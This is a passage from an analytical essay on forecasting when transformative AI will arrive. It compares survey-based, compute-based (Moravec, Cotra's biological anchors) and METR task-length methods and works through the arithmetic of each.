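Hanson's method holds up better in robotics. Aaron Dollar's answer for robotic grasping was under 1%, although Dollar had noticed acceleration. Robots have improved a great deal since. But in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports that in November 2026 Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was still only predicting that AI would control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed by the next year. Other answers are hard to score. Timothy Meese's 5% for early human vision, for example, may refer to how well scientists understand human vision instead of how well machines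 see.

The experts may well have been right that between 1992 and 2012 AI covered only 5% of the distance. But the assumption that the next decades would be like the previous ones was wrong, at least for language and analogy.

Hanson was also right to distrust direct forecasts, but at least some of them were wrong in the opposite direction from the one he expected. Todd describes a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers in which the median date for AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

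### The long wait in 2025

By 2025 few arguments for a long wait depended on surveys, but most still depended on whether growth was assumed to be linear or exponential. One argument from early that year measured progress by how many reasoning steps an AI could take when each depended on the one before. The new reasoning models could manage perhaps four, while original research takes hundreds or thousands, many of them implicit in concepts that people have built up over years. If each extra step took a similar amount of time to achieve, naive extrapolation gave a wait of around 15 years. The figure of four was a guess, and the argument came with the caveat that reasoning might turn out to be a single trick, in which case models could get from four steps to a thousand in two years.

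Critics measured the same ability by the length of the tasks AI could complete. Going from 30-minute tasks to 64-hour tasks takes seven doublings, or three and a half years at six months each. The two sides disagreed more about whether the ability would grow linearly or exponentially, and less about what the models could do in 2025.

*Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a forum post from the same year, attacked the task-length forecasts. The evaluator METR had extrapolated its trend to predict that AI would be able to do month-long tasks between late 2028 and early 2031. The post objected that the trend rested on few data points and that important new ideas can take as long as a PhD to develop. It also argued that the trend already included any help AI was giving programmers, so forecasters shouldn't add a further speed-up. For these reasons, its author expected human-level AI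 between the mid-2030s and 2040.

The objection about PhDs adds only a little over three years to the estimate, at the seven-month doubling time that METR had measured. Four years is 48 times as long as a month, which is 5.6 doublings. The resulting date is between about 2032 and 2034. The author wrote that seeing novel insights from AI would be the main thing to change their mind, and in 2026 added a note to the post: "It looks like I was wrong!" According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October of that year.

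In the most careful version of the case, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) argued that no benchmark measures the ability to automate remote work, and that revenue is a more reliable measure. People in the United States earn about $7.4 trillion a year from work that can be done at home. Scaling that up to the world, and adjusting for countries with fewer such jobs, gives a revenue threshold for automating remote work of roughly $20 trillion a year. If the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, kept growing at the same exponential rate, it would reach that threshold in seven or eight years.

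But Nvidia's revenue had been growing linearly since early 2023, by about $20 billion a year every quarter, and at that speed it would take centuries. Erdil thought this much too pessimistic, and chose a forecast in between, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. A simple example shows how much this matters. Suppose that revenue has seven doublings to go, and the first one takes a year:

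| Growth rate after each doubling | Time for seven doublings |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 7 years |
| 30% lower | 26 years |
| Halved, as in linear growth | 127 years |

Erdil's median was about 20 years, with a 30% chance of full automation of remote work within ten. The precedent was the internet industry, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but, after inflation, doubled at most twice in the next 25 years. This argument avoids the main mistake in the linear method because it doesn't assume that growth stays linear or that inputs can grow forever. But it depends on revenue being a good measure of what AI can do, and AI might be able to do a job years before businesses pay for it on a large scale.

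Erdil's estimates have also been getting shorter. Erdil's median in *AI Timelines* in 2023 was 40 years, or 2063. In 2025 it was 2045, and by November 2026, Patel reports, it was 2040 for full automation. The milestones differ slightly, but the median date moved about 23 years earlier in three years. Erdil still doubts that AI will soon speed up its own research enough to bring the date much nearer.

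By 2026, people who expected a long wait were often thinking of AI's effects rather than its abilities. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, recalls that a decade earlier people often debated whether AGI was over a century away or might come in as little as 20 years. Now even people who are relatively sceptical of extreme risks from AI often expect AGI within five or ten years, but Cotra suspects that many of them also expect AGI to take much longer to transform the physical world. Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the view that AI is a "normal technology" that will require a lot of adaptation but won't put everyone out of work when a laboratory reaches some milestone. Like Hanson, Narayanan allows for an exception if something breaks the pattern, such as AI systems that improve their own successors.

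## Computing power as a clock: Moore's law and the cost of a human-level system

To use computing power as a yardstick, a forecaster has to say how much of it a human-level AI requires. The human brain is the only existing system with human-level intelligence, so most forecasters have started by estimating how much computing the brain does.

### Matching the speed of the brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec made a well-known early attempt to predict human-level AI from the growth of computing power in his 1988 book, *Mind Children*. Scientists understand the retina better than most of the brain, so Moravec estimated the computing needed to do the retina's job and from that concluded that the whole brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second. Hardware trends implied that a supercomputer would reach that speed by about 2010. According to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, one did so in 2008,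 but human-level AI did not arrive then.

Moravec may not have predicted human-level AI by 2010. Yudkowsky's essay, which gives Moravec invented dialogue, attributes that date to him, as does *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which adds that in 1999 he moved it to 2040. But commenters on the essay checked Moravec's book and found predictions that a humanlike computer would cost $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030, and that human-level machines would arrive around 2028. On that reading, the forecast hasn't failed yet. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, used the same method in about 2000 and, like Kurzweil, got a date in the late 2020s.

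Moravec pointed out that misjudging the brain's speed by a factor of a thousand would shift the date by only 20 years. A more serious problem is that the method counts only the computing needed to run a human-level AI. Developers now make AI by training a model, which means running it on huge numbers of examples and gradually adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Training takes vastly more computing than running the finished model. The computing needed for training was easy to overlook in 1988, when programmers wrote most AI by hand.

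By 2020, a supercomputer in Japan could perform about 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, a hundred times a typical estimate for the brain. It could probably have run a human-level AI if one had existed, but training one might have taken it 300,000 years.

### Cotra's anchors

Cotra's Bio Anchors forecast therefore estimated the cost of training. Its main version reached a figure in five steps:

1. The brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, and each fires about once a second. Counting each firing as one FLOP gives 10¹⁵ FLOP a second.
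2. Cotra guessed that a machine using the algorithms of 2020 would need ten times as much, or 10¹⁶.
3. If the model had the same ratio of parameters to computing as existing neural networks, it would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. GPT-3 had about 10¹¹.
4. Larger models need more training data. Extrapolating from existing models gave about 10¹³ examples for a model of this size.
5. Running the model on 10¹³ examples of one second each takes 10²⁹ FLOP. Cotra's own central figure was 10³⁰, probably because the calculation combined whole probability distributions and not just the middle values.

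The examples might have to be much longer than a second, though. Short examples are enough if an AI can learn to write books by learning to write good sentences, but if it has to finish a book before getting feedback, each example could represent months of work. Cotra called the length of each example the horizon length, considered it the largest source of uncertainty in the forecast, and used three versions of it.

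There were also three other anchors. One counted the computation in a human brain between birth and the age of 32. Another used the size of the human genome as the number of parameters. The last counted the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons evolved. (Nearly all of this is nematode worms, which are so numerous that Cotra could ignore every other animal.) Epoch AI gives these medians for the training computation each anchor implies:

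| Anchor | FLOP, using 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized model, examples of up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Human genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized model, 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized model, 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| All of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% is for the possibility that all of these are too low. (Epoch AI's summary swaps the weights for the shortest and longest examples, but other summaries agree on the ones here.)

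Cotra gave the lifetime anchor little weight because its estimate seemed too low. Before adjustment, a human lifetime comes to only about 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times what it took to train GPT-3. Cotra raised the figure because human inventions tend to be less efficient than evolved ones. Even the higher figure implied a substantial chance that some existing project had already used enough computing for transformative AI, and there was no sign that one had.

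### Cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms

Most of these training runs were far beyond anyone's budget. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, so a run of 10³³ FLOP would have cost $10 quadrillion, around a hundred times the annual output of the world economy. Cotra expected three trends to close the gap:

growth in effective compute = growth in FLOP per dollar × growth in spending × growth in algorithmic efficiency

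Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years, and that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, with spending doubling every two years after that. Cotra also assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years. Computing per dollar, spending and algorithmic efficiency would then grow about 1.32, 1.41 and 1.32 times a year, so effective compute would grow about 2.5-fold a year. Cotra expected faster growth before 2025, while spending was catching up to the $1 billion level, which is probably why *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives the assumed rate as 3.6-fold.

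None of the trends could continue forever, so Cotra capped spending at 1% of the largest country's GDP, based on projects like the Manhattan Project, and expected chip prices to level off after falling by a factor of a million. Cotra also limited algorithmic improvement to between one and five orders of magnitude, depending on the anchor. The result was a 10% chance that someone could afford to train a transformative model by 2031, 50% by 2052 (which Cotra rounded to 2050) and 78% by 2100.

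People can accept numbers like these without accepting the conclusion. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put answers from superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, in a 2022 tournament into Cotra's model. Their figures for chip prices and spending implied about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When the organisers asked about transformative AI directly, the median superforecaster gave it a 3.75% chance. Either the superforecasters thought that enough computing power wouldn't produce transformative AI, or they hadn't worked out what their own answers implied.

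### The calculation with measured growth rates

The arithmetic is easiest in orders of magnitude, which let us add growth rates instead of multiplying them. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that in recent years, by Epoch AI's measurements, the computing used in the largest training runs has grown 3.6-fold a year and algorithms have become 3.0 times more efficient each year. The 3.6-fold figure matches Cotra's assumed growth in effective compute only by coincidence. Together, the two trends make effective compute grow 10.7-fold, or 1.03 orders of magnitude, a year.

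The calculation starts from xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, which Epoch AI estimates was the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Cotra's estimates of the compute needed for transformative AI assume 2020 algorithms, so Grok-3's figure must be adjusted for five years of algorithmic progress. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the adjustment is a factor of 243, or 2.4 orders of magnitude. Grok-3's training was therefore equivalent to about 10²⁸·⁴ FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

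The most heavily weighted finish line is 3 × 10³⁴, or about 10³⁴·⁵. Alexander considers it the most plausible one too, and notes that using it alone would barely have changed Cotra's forecast. The remaining distance is:

34.5 − 28.4 = 6.1 orders of magnitude

At 1.03 a year, that takes 5.9 years from February 2025, to the beginning of 2031. In December 2026, ΔT is therefore about four years.

This calculation assumes that training computation continues to grow 3.6-fold every year through 2031. By that year it would be almost 2,000 times Grok-3's level, and most of the increase would have to come from higher spending.

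### How long the surge can last

Carl Shulman, commenting on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argued that the current growth in spending should lead people to put more probability on the next decade or so. Computing power for AI has historically grown by many orders of magnitude while the number of researchers has grown by only a few, so Shulman thinks forecasts should focus most on computing power. Companies can increase their spending much faster than the economy grows, but only for a limited time. After that, computing power can grow only as fast as chip improvements and economic growth allow.

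Suppose the computing power needed for transformative AI is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude within some range. The chance that transformative AI arrives in a given year then depends on how much of the range the field crosses that year. At present the field crosses 0.56 orders of magnitude of physical computing power a year. If chips got 35% more cost-effective each year and spending grew with the economy at 3%, it would cross only 0.14. A year at the present rate would be about four times as likely to produce transformative AI as a year at the slower rate.

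Going from 10²⁶ to 10²⁹ FLOP takes 5.4 years at the current rate, but going from 10²⁹ to 10³² at the slower rate would take 21 years. So if the surge ends without producing transformative AI, people should expect a longer wait than they did during it.

Estimates made in 2025 put the main limits a few orders of magnitude above the largest models of the time:

| Limit | Largest training run | Date reached at 3.6-fold growth |
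|---|---|---|
| Electricity | about 10²⁹ FLOP | mid-2030 |
| Chip production and training data | about 10³⁰ FLOP | spring 2032 |
| Communication delays inside data centres | about 10³¹ FLOP | early 2034 |

Money may run short at about the same time as electricity. After 2030, each leading company would need to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres to train its next generation of models, and about as much again to serve them to customers, for a total approaching $1 trillion. Investors probably wouldn't pay that much unless AGI looked close, in which case they might, so the financial limit is weakest when AGI is near.

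To see how much a slowdown would matter, suppose that the surge ends when training runs reach the electricity limit in mid-2030. Computing then grows at the slower rate above, and algorithms improve by only 30% a year, because researchers have less additional computing for experiments:

| Finish line | Current growth continues | Surge ends in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 10³² (examples of up to 17 minutes) | 2028 | 2028 |
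| 10³³ (genome) | 2029 | 2029 |
| 3 × 10³⁴ (17 minutes to 12 days) | 2031 | 2032 |
| 10³⁷ (12 days to 32 years) | 2033 | 2042 |
| 10⁴¹ (evolution) | 2037 | 2058 |

The slowdown barely affects the three lower finish lines, because the field reaches them during the surge or just after it. It delays the highest one by about two decades. Someone who trusts this method but is unsure of the finish line should therefore put a lot of probability on the next six years and spread the rest thinly over several decades.

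### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thinks this approach starts from the wrong quantity. The brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. Brains and chips use energy in such different ways that the comparison is useless. Yudkowsky argues that they use computation just as differently, and that people take the comparison of computation seriously only because they know less about it.

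Most neurons can't fire more than about 200 times a second, so the brain has time for only about 100 steps in a row when it recognises a face. It makes up for this by doing an enormous number of things at once. A chip can do billions of steps in a row, which should let it do some of the same work with far fewer operations. Yudkowsky therefore expects a good design to need less computing than the brain uses, by an amount that depends on how well people understand the problem.

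The second of Cotra's five steps, the adjustment from brains to machines, has a related problem. David Schneider-Joseph, in a comment quoted in *Open Thread 422*, points out that the adjustment relied mostly on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they contain little information about the algorithms of 2020. Yet Cotra treats the result as the computing requirement for 2020 and reduces it every year after that. If the same requirement had applied in 2000, twenty years of progress at 30% a year would have made it 190 times smaller by 2020.

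Yudkowsky also expects new methods to change the computing requirement. AI companies look for the cheapest route to their goals, and over thirty years they would probably find one nobody had thought of in 2020. A natural reply is that Cotra's model already covers this, since it includes a rate of algorithmic progress that anyone who expects faster progress can raise.

Yudkowsky answers by applying Cotra's rate to the past, where it implies that AI became roughly fifty times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. If better methods had only made AI more efficient, researchers could have matched any AI of 2021 using the methods of 2006 and about fifty times as much computing power. But in 2006 they didn't know how to use that much computing power. The leading entry in a 2007 contest to predict people's film ratings averaged the results of 107 separate models, because making one model bigger didn't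 help much.

An experiment with chess programs, which Paul Christiano describes in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, gives some support to both sides. With modern software, someone could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by much more than a factor of a thousand, so hardware contributed far more on that test. But software looks more important if the goal is to play as well as the programs of 2015, because the 1995 programs basically can't reach that level on any amount of hardware.

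Another commenter, Mark Xu, offers a way to reconcile these results. More computing power improves each method only up to a limit, and the main benefit of a new method is to raise that limit. If researchers usually find the next method soon after they have the hardware for it, AI will improve roughly in line with computing power, even though computing power alone would not be enough. This is probably the best defence of Cotra's approach, but it doesn't show that the brain is the right benchmark for how much computing power is needed.

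Yudkowsky was also suspicious because Cotra's 2020 forecast had a median of 2050, which fit a joke known as Platt's law, that every forecast puts human-level AI thirty years away. A model with enough uncertain inputs can produce a plausible-sounding date whether or not it reflects reality. Yudkowsky thought the true date was probably earlier.

### Which input was wrong

By 2026 it was fairly clear that Yudkowsky had been right about the direction of the error in Cotra's forecast. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that her assumptions about chip prices and spending were close, but that algorithms improved by 200% a year rather than the assumed 30%.

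Cotra had warned that, of all the inputs, the rate of algorithmic progress had the least research behind it. The estimate came mainly from one study of image recognition, which found that researchers in 2019 could match AlexNet, a leading model from 2012, with 44 times less computing power. That means the computing power required halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers couldn't yet optimise for it directly, as they could for an image-recognition benchmark.

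This adjustment accounts for less than a third of the error, measured in orders of magnitude. Even 68% a year was far too low. Later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between tasks. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, and researchers have already found most of the improvements on easy tasks, while many remain at the frontier.

Alexander doesn't give a separate date for the effect of this one input, but dividing the forecast's 12 orders of magnitude by different growth rates does. The assumed growth of 3.6-fold a year, divided by 1.3 for algorithms, leaves 2.8-fold for physical computing, where the measured figure was 3.6:

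| Inputs corrected | Growth in effective compute | Time to cover the distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6-fold a year | 21.6 years |
| Physical computing only | 4.7-fold | 17.9 years |
| Algorithms only | 8.3-fold | 13.1 years |
| Both | 10.7-fold | 11.7 years |

Correcting the algorithms alone brings the date forward by eight and a half years, from about 2041 to 2033. Correcting everything else as well gains less than a year and a half more. (Cotra's actual median was later than 2041 partly because the full model had growth slow down over time.)

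Crox reran Davidson's extended model with measured growth rates and got a date of about 2030, but this is weaker evidence for those rates than it looks, because Crox also lowered the compute required for full automation. The new growth rates alone moved the model's date from 2040 to late 2034. Crox then estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Given Davidson's assumptions about how automation increases with effective compute, that estimate lowered the requirement from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³². Both changes together moved the date to late 2028, and 2030 was the average over three scenarios. The 2.5% estimate accounts for about half of the shift and is hard to check.

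Some people noticed the weak point early. In a critique mainly about Moore's law, the blogger Nostalgebraist remarked that the algorithmic forecast rested on a single paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, correctly guessed in 2022 that algorithms would improve faster than forecast. Hobbhahn also criticised Cotra for using single values for algorithmic progress and chip prices instead of ranges, which would have given early dates more probability.

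It's less clear whether Yudkowsky's reasons were right. Alexander argues that no new paradigm had appeared by February 2026. AI had improved mostly by scaling up the methods of 2020, and the measured trends had been smooth except for a jump around 2024, when companies began using much more computing power for each answer. Alexander thinks that jump was too small to explain an error of twenty years. On this account, Cotra correctly predicted how AI would improve but misjudged the speed.

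But the jump is a problem for anyone who still measures progress by training computation. Earlier models in OpenAI's GPT series each used about a hundred times as much computation as the one before. GPT-5 probably used only two or three times as much as GPT-4, and less than GPT-4.5, which came out before it. A forecaster who looked only at the size of training runs would have concluded that progress had nearly stopped. Effective compute can account for GPT-5 by crediting it with much better algorithms, but forecasters then have to test what the model can do to estimate how much better those algorithms are.

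## The case for a few years: extending the trend in task length

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, has given AI models going back to GPT-2 in 2019 tasks that skilled people have already done, to see how long the tasks can get before the models start to fail. The length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take a person, has grown exponentially, from a couple of seconds to about a working week in November 2026. If the growth continues at a constant rate, then sometime between summer 2028 and spring 2030 AI will be able to do tasks that take a person a year.

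### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of thirty takes eight hours. A program can score every answer.

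METR timed more than 800 attempts at the tasks by professionals with about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task completed once in one hour and once in four hours counts as a two-hour task. The researchers had to estimate the lengths of 21 tasks themselves. Each AI then attempted each task about eight times.

AI models failed more often on longer tasks, and the logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation in their average success rates. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggests a reason, which is that models struggle more with stringing many steps together than with any single step. For each model, the researchers fitted a curve of this form:

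P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the length of the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is *h*, the task length at which its chance of success is one half. The 80% horizon is the length at which that chance is 80%, and for the models in the study it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If it is five times shorter, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours will succeed on 80% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 200-hour tasks.

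A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks close to its 50% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works on them, and models usually finish several times faster.

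The last step is to plot the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

### From seven months to 3.6

The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, which is nearly twelve doublings in a little over six years. Using all the leading models in between, Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days (about seven months), with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

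The o3 model was already above the trend line, and most later estimates of the doubling time have been shorter. In August 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimated time horizons on a separate machine learning benchmark and found a doubling time of 4.8 months.

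METR's latest figures, published on 20 November, are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months, and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time |
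|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 2019 to early 2025 | 6.8 months |
| Kwa and colleagues | 2024 only | 4.7 months |
| Greenblatt | 2024 only | 6.1 months |
| Greenblatt | 2025, up to August | 4.4 months |
| *WeirdML Time Horizons* | mid-2023 to early 2026 | 4.8 months |
| METR's November 2026 update | recent models | 3.6 months |

The two estimates for 2024 differ by six weeks, probably because few leading models came out that year. But the difference between the first and last rows is large, since a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 3.3 each year and a 3.6-month one multiplies it by ten.

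The acceleration could be an illusion if some doublings are easier than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's results for 26 models and finds that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long differ surprisingly little in how hard they are for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, so some of the growth after it was in this easier range. But this can't explain the latest speed-up, because the leading models were well past 30 minutes by the spring of 2025.

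A more likely cause is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Companies have been spending much more on it, and it works best when a program can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) points out that it is harder to use for tasks like choosing a research direction, where success is slow to confirm. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures of AI progress, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the training budget, spending on it can't grow much faster than the budget itself. The doubling time could then rise back towards seven months.

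### The record of forecasts based on the trend

This forecast is based on what models can do, measured in a unit that anyone who has had a job understands. Unlike a forecast based on computing power, it doesn't need an estimate of what the brain does. The AI Futures Project has called METR's tasks "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes that description before criticising how people use the results.

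The trend also covers a very wide range of models. METR found that an exponential fitted the horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Even if every horizon were ten times too long, the projected dates would be only a year later at the recent rate and just under two years later at the older one.

Forecasters who relied on the older rate have also done badly. On 14 January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted the longest 50% horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The longest at the time was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. If the horizon doubled every seven months, it would reach about 18 hours thirteen months after that release. Cotra raised the prediction to 24 hours in case the recent, faster rate continued, and gave a 20% chance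 that the horizon would be under about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be over about 40.

Within weeks METR had measured the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. Going from 5 hours to 12 takes more than half the doublings needed to get from 5 to 24, so more than half of the progress expected for the year had apparently happened by February. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra warned against taking the measurement literally, because its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. But the model had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. Cotra no longer found it very plausible that AI would still fail half of 24-hour tasks at the end of the year, and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by then.

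Professional forecasters made a similar mistake. According to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026), superforecasters expected the 80% horizon to reach three to four hours by the end of 2026, but Anthropic's Claude Mythos reached 3 hours 6 minutes in May.

People who expected a sudden jump have been wrong too. Greenblatt found some of the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling, and thought such progress might mean an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of less than two and a half hours. Cotra's revised guess of over 100 hours also looks too high. A 40-hour working week is three doublings from Opus 4.5's five hours in about a year, or one doubling every four months. This comparison is rough because METR used different tasks for the two measurements. But extending the recent trend from November 2025 would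 have given about 50 hours for November 2026, closer than either of Cotra's guesses.

### Working out ΔT

The calculation below starts from a 50% horizon of 40 hours in November 2026. (The reports of a working week don't mention a success rate, but 50% is the one METR usually uses.) With a finish line of one working year, or 2,000 hours, and a doubling time of 3.6 months, it goes:

2,000 ÷ 40 = 50

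log₂(50) = 5.64 doublings

5.64 × 3.6 months = 20.3 months

That puts one-year tasks in the summer of 2028. Other finish lines and doubling times give:

| Finish line | Doublings to go | ΔT at 3.6 months | ΔT at 5 months | ΔT at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 2.1 | 7 months | 10 months | 14 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | 20 months | 28 months | 40 months |
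| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 7.2 | 26 months | 36 months | 51 months |

The longest wait in the table ends in early 2031. If the doubling time kept shrinking, as some forecasters expect, every wait would be shorter than the table shows.

### Choosing a task length as the finish line

METR's method doesn't identify the task length at which AI becomes transformative. In 2026, Kokotajlo lowered his task-length threshold for automated coding from three years to one, and people can reasonably argue for much shorter thresholds.

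*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* explains part of the difficulty. A one-degree rise in temperature is the same amount of warming wherever it starts, but AI capability has no scale with equal steps. Going from five minutes to an hour and going from a month to a year both multiply the horizon by twelve. We don't know whether they are equally large improvements, or whether the second is necessary for transformative AI.

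A year-long project might not count as a year-long task, because people rarely do one as a single piece of work. METR counts only tasks that nobody can easily split up, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks. Debugging a single failing test fits that definition well, but a month-long software project usually doesn't, because a team can divide it up and work on the parts at the same time. Cotra compares such projects to an arithmetic test with a hundred questions, which is a hundred tasks of thirty seconds each.

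If large projects are all like that, AIs that can consistently do 80-hour tasks could complete projects of any size, with some managing the others. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project so cleanly might itself be a two-month task. But a horizon of two months is only three doublings away, which would take 11 months at the recent rate. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, so that a project wouldn't count as harder just because it contains more work.

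Other considerations suggest that the trend may have to reach longer tasks before AI is transformative. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes someone new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues tested people on problems in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and AI performance matched what would be expected from the contractors' times. A month of work by an experienced employee could therefore correspond to between 835 and 3,000 of METR's hours. METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds much shorter horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google.

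One working year therefore seems a better finish line than one month, at least for an AI that can replace experienced software engineers. It might still be too short for transformative AI, since most of the economy isn't software.

### Demanding more than 50% success

Employers would not keep an engineer who failed at half of the work, so many forecasters prefer the 80% horizon. The 50% and 80% horizons double at nearly the same rate, so the choice mainly changes the starting point. If the 80% horizon is five times shorter, it is now about eight hours. That fits the measurement of Claude Mythos, because a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes in May would have grown to about ten hours by November at the recent rate.

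Toby Ord made a similar calculation in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), using a gap of two doublings between the 50% and 80% horizons. If each doubling takes seven months, AI would go from succeeding at a task 50% of the time to succeeding 80% of the time in 14 months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same improvement would take about seven months.

The same curve can give a rough answer for a much stricter standard:

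| Required success rate | Horizon in November 2026 | ΔT to one-year tasks, doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 20 months |
| 80% | 8 hours | 29 months |
| 99% | 12 minutes | 48 months |

The last row is speculative. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Still, someone who thinks transformative AI must be almost perfectly reliable should expect to wait more than twice as long as someone who would accept 50% reliability.

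Developers could overcome some of this by having an AI try a task several times and keeping the attempt that works. That requires an easy way to recognise success, and retrying would not have helped GPT-5 with the one-third of tasks that it failed every time.

### Running out of long tasks

To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that are too hard for the model, and these have become scarce. METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January 2026, but only 31 took eight hours or more. It had timed people on only five of those 31, and the lengths of the rest were estimates. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* counts only five tasks of 16 hours or more.

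When a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, a few results at the top of the scale determine where the curve crosses 50%. This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide, running from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the recent rate. Since May, METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), an economic study of AI coding, leaves out models above that limit when it fits the trend, then extends the line to 2,000 hours, seven doublings beyond the cutoff.

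Errors in the recorded lengths can also bias the result. Some tasks listed as very long are shorter than recorded, so solving them inflates a model's measured horizon. In a note from March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for this might reduce the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, but could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. A 30% reduction would add about two months to ΔT at the recent rate.

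The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, published on 29 November, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same amount shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope.

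A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which take about four months at the recent rate. That is more than half of the seven-month wait for one-month tasks, but only a sixth of the wait for three-year tasks. The reanalysis couldn't check whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people. If METR did, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true trend would be faster than the measured one.

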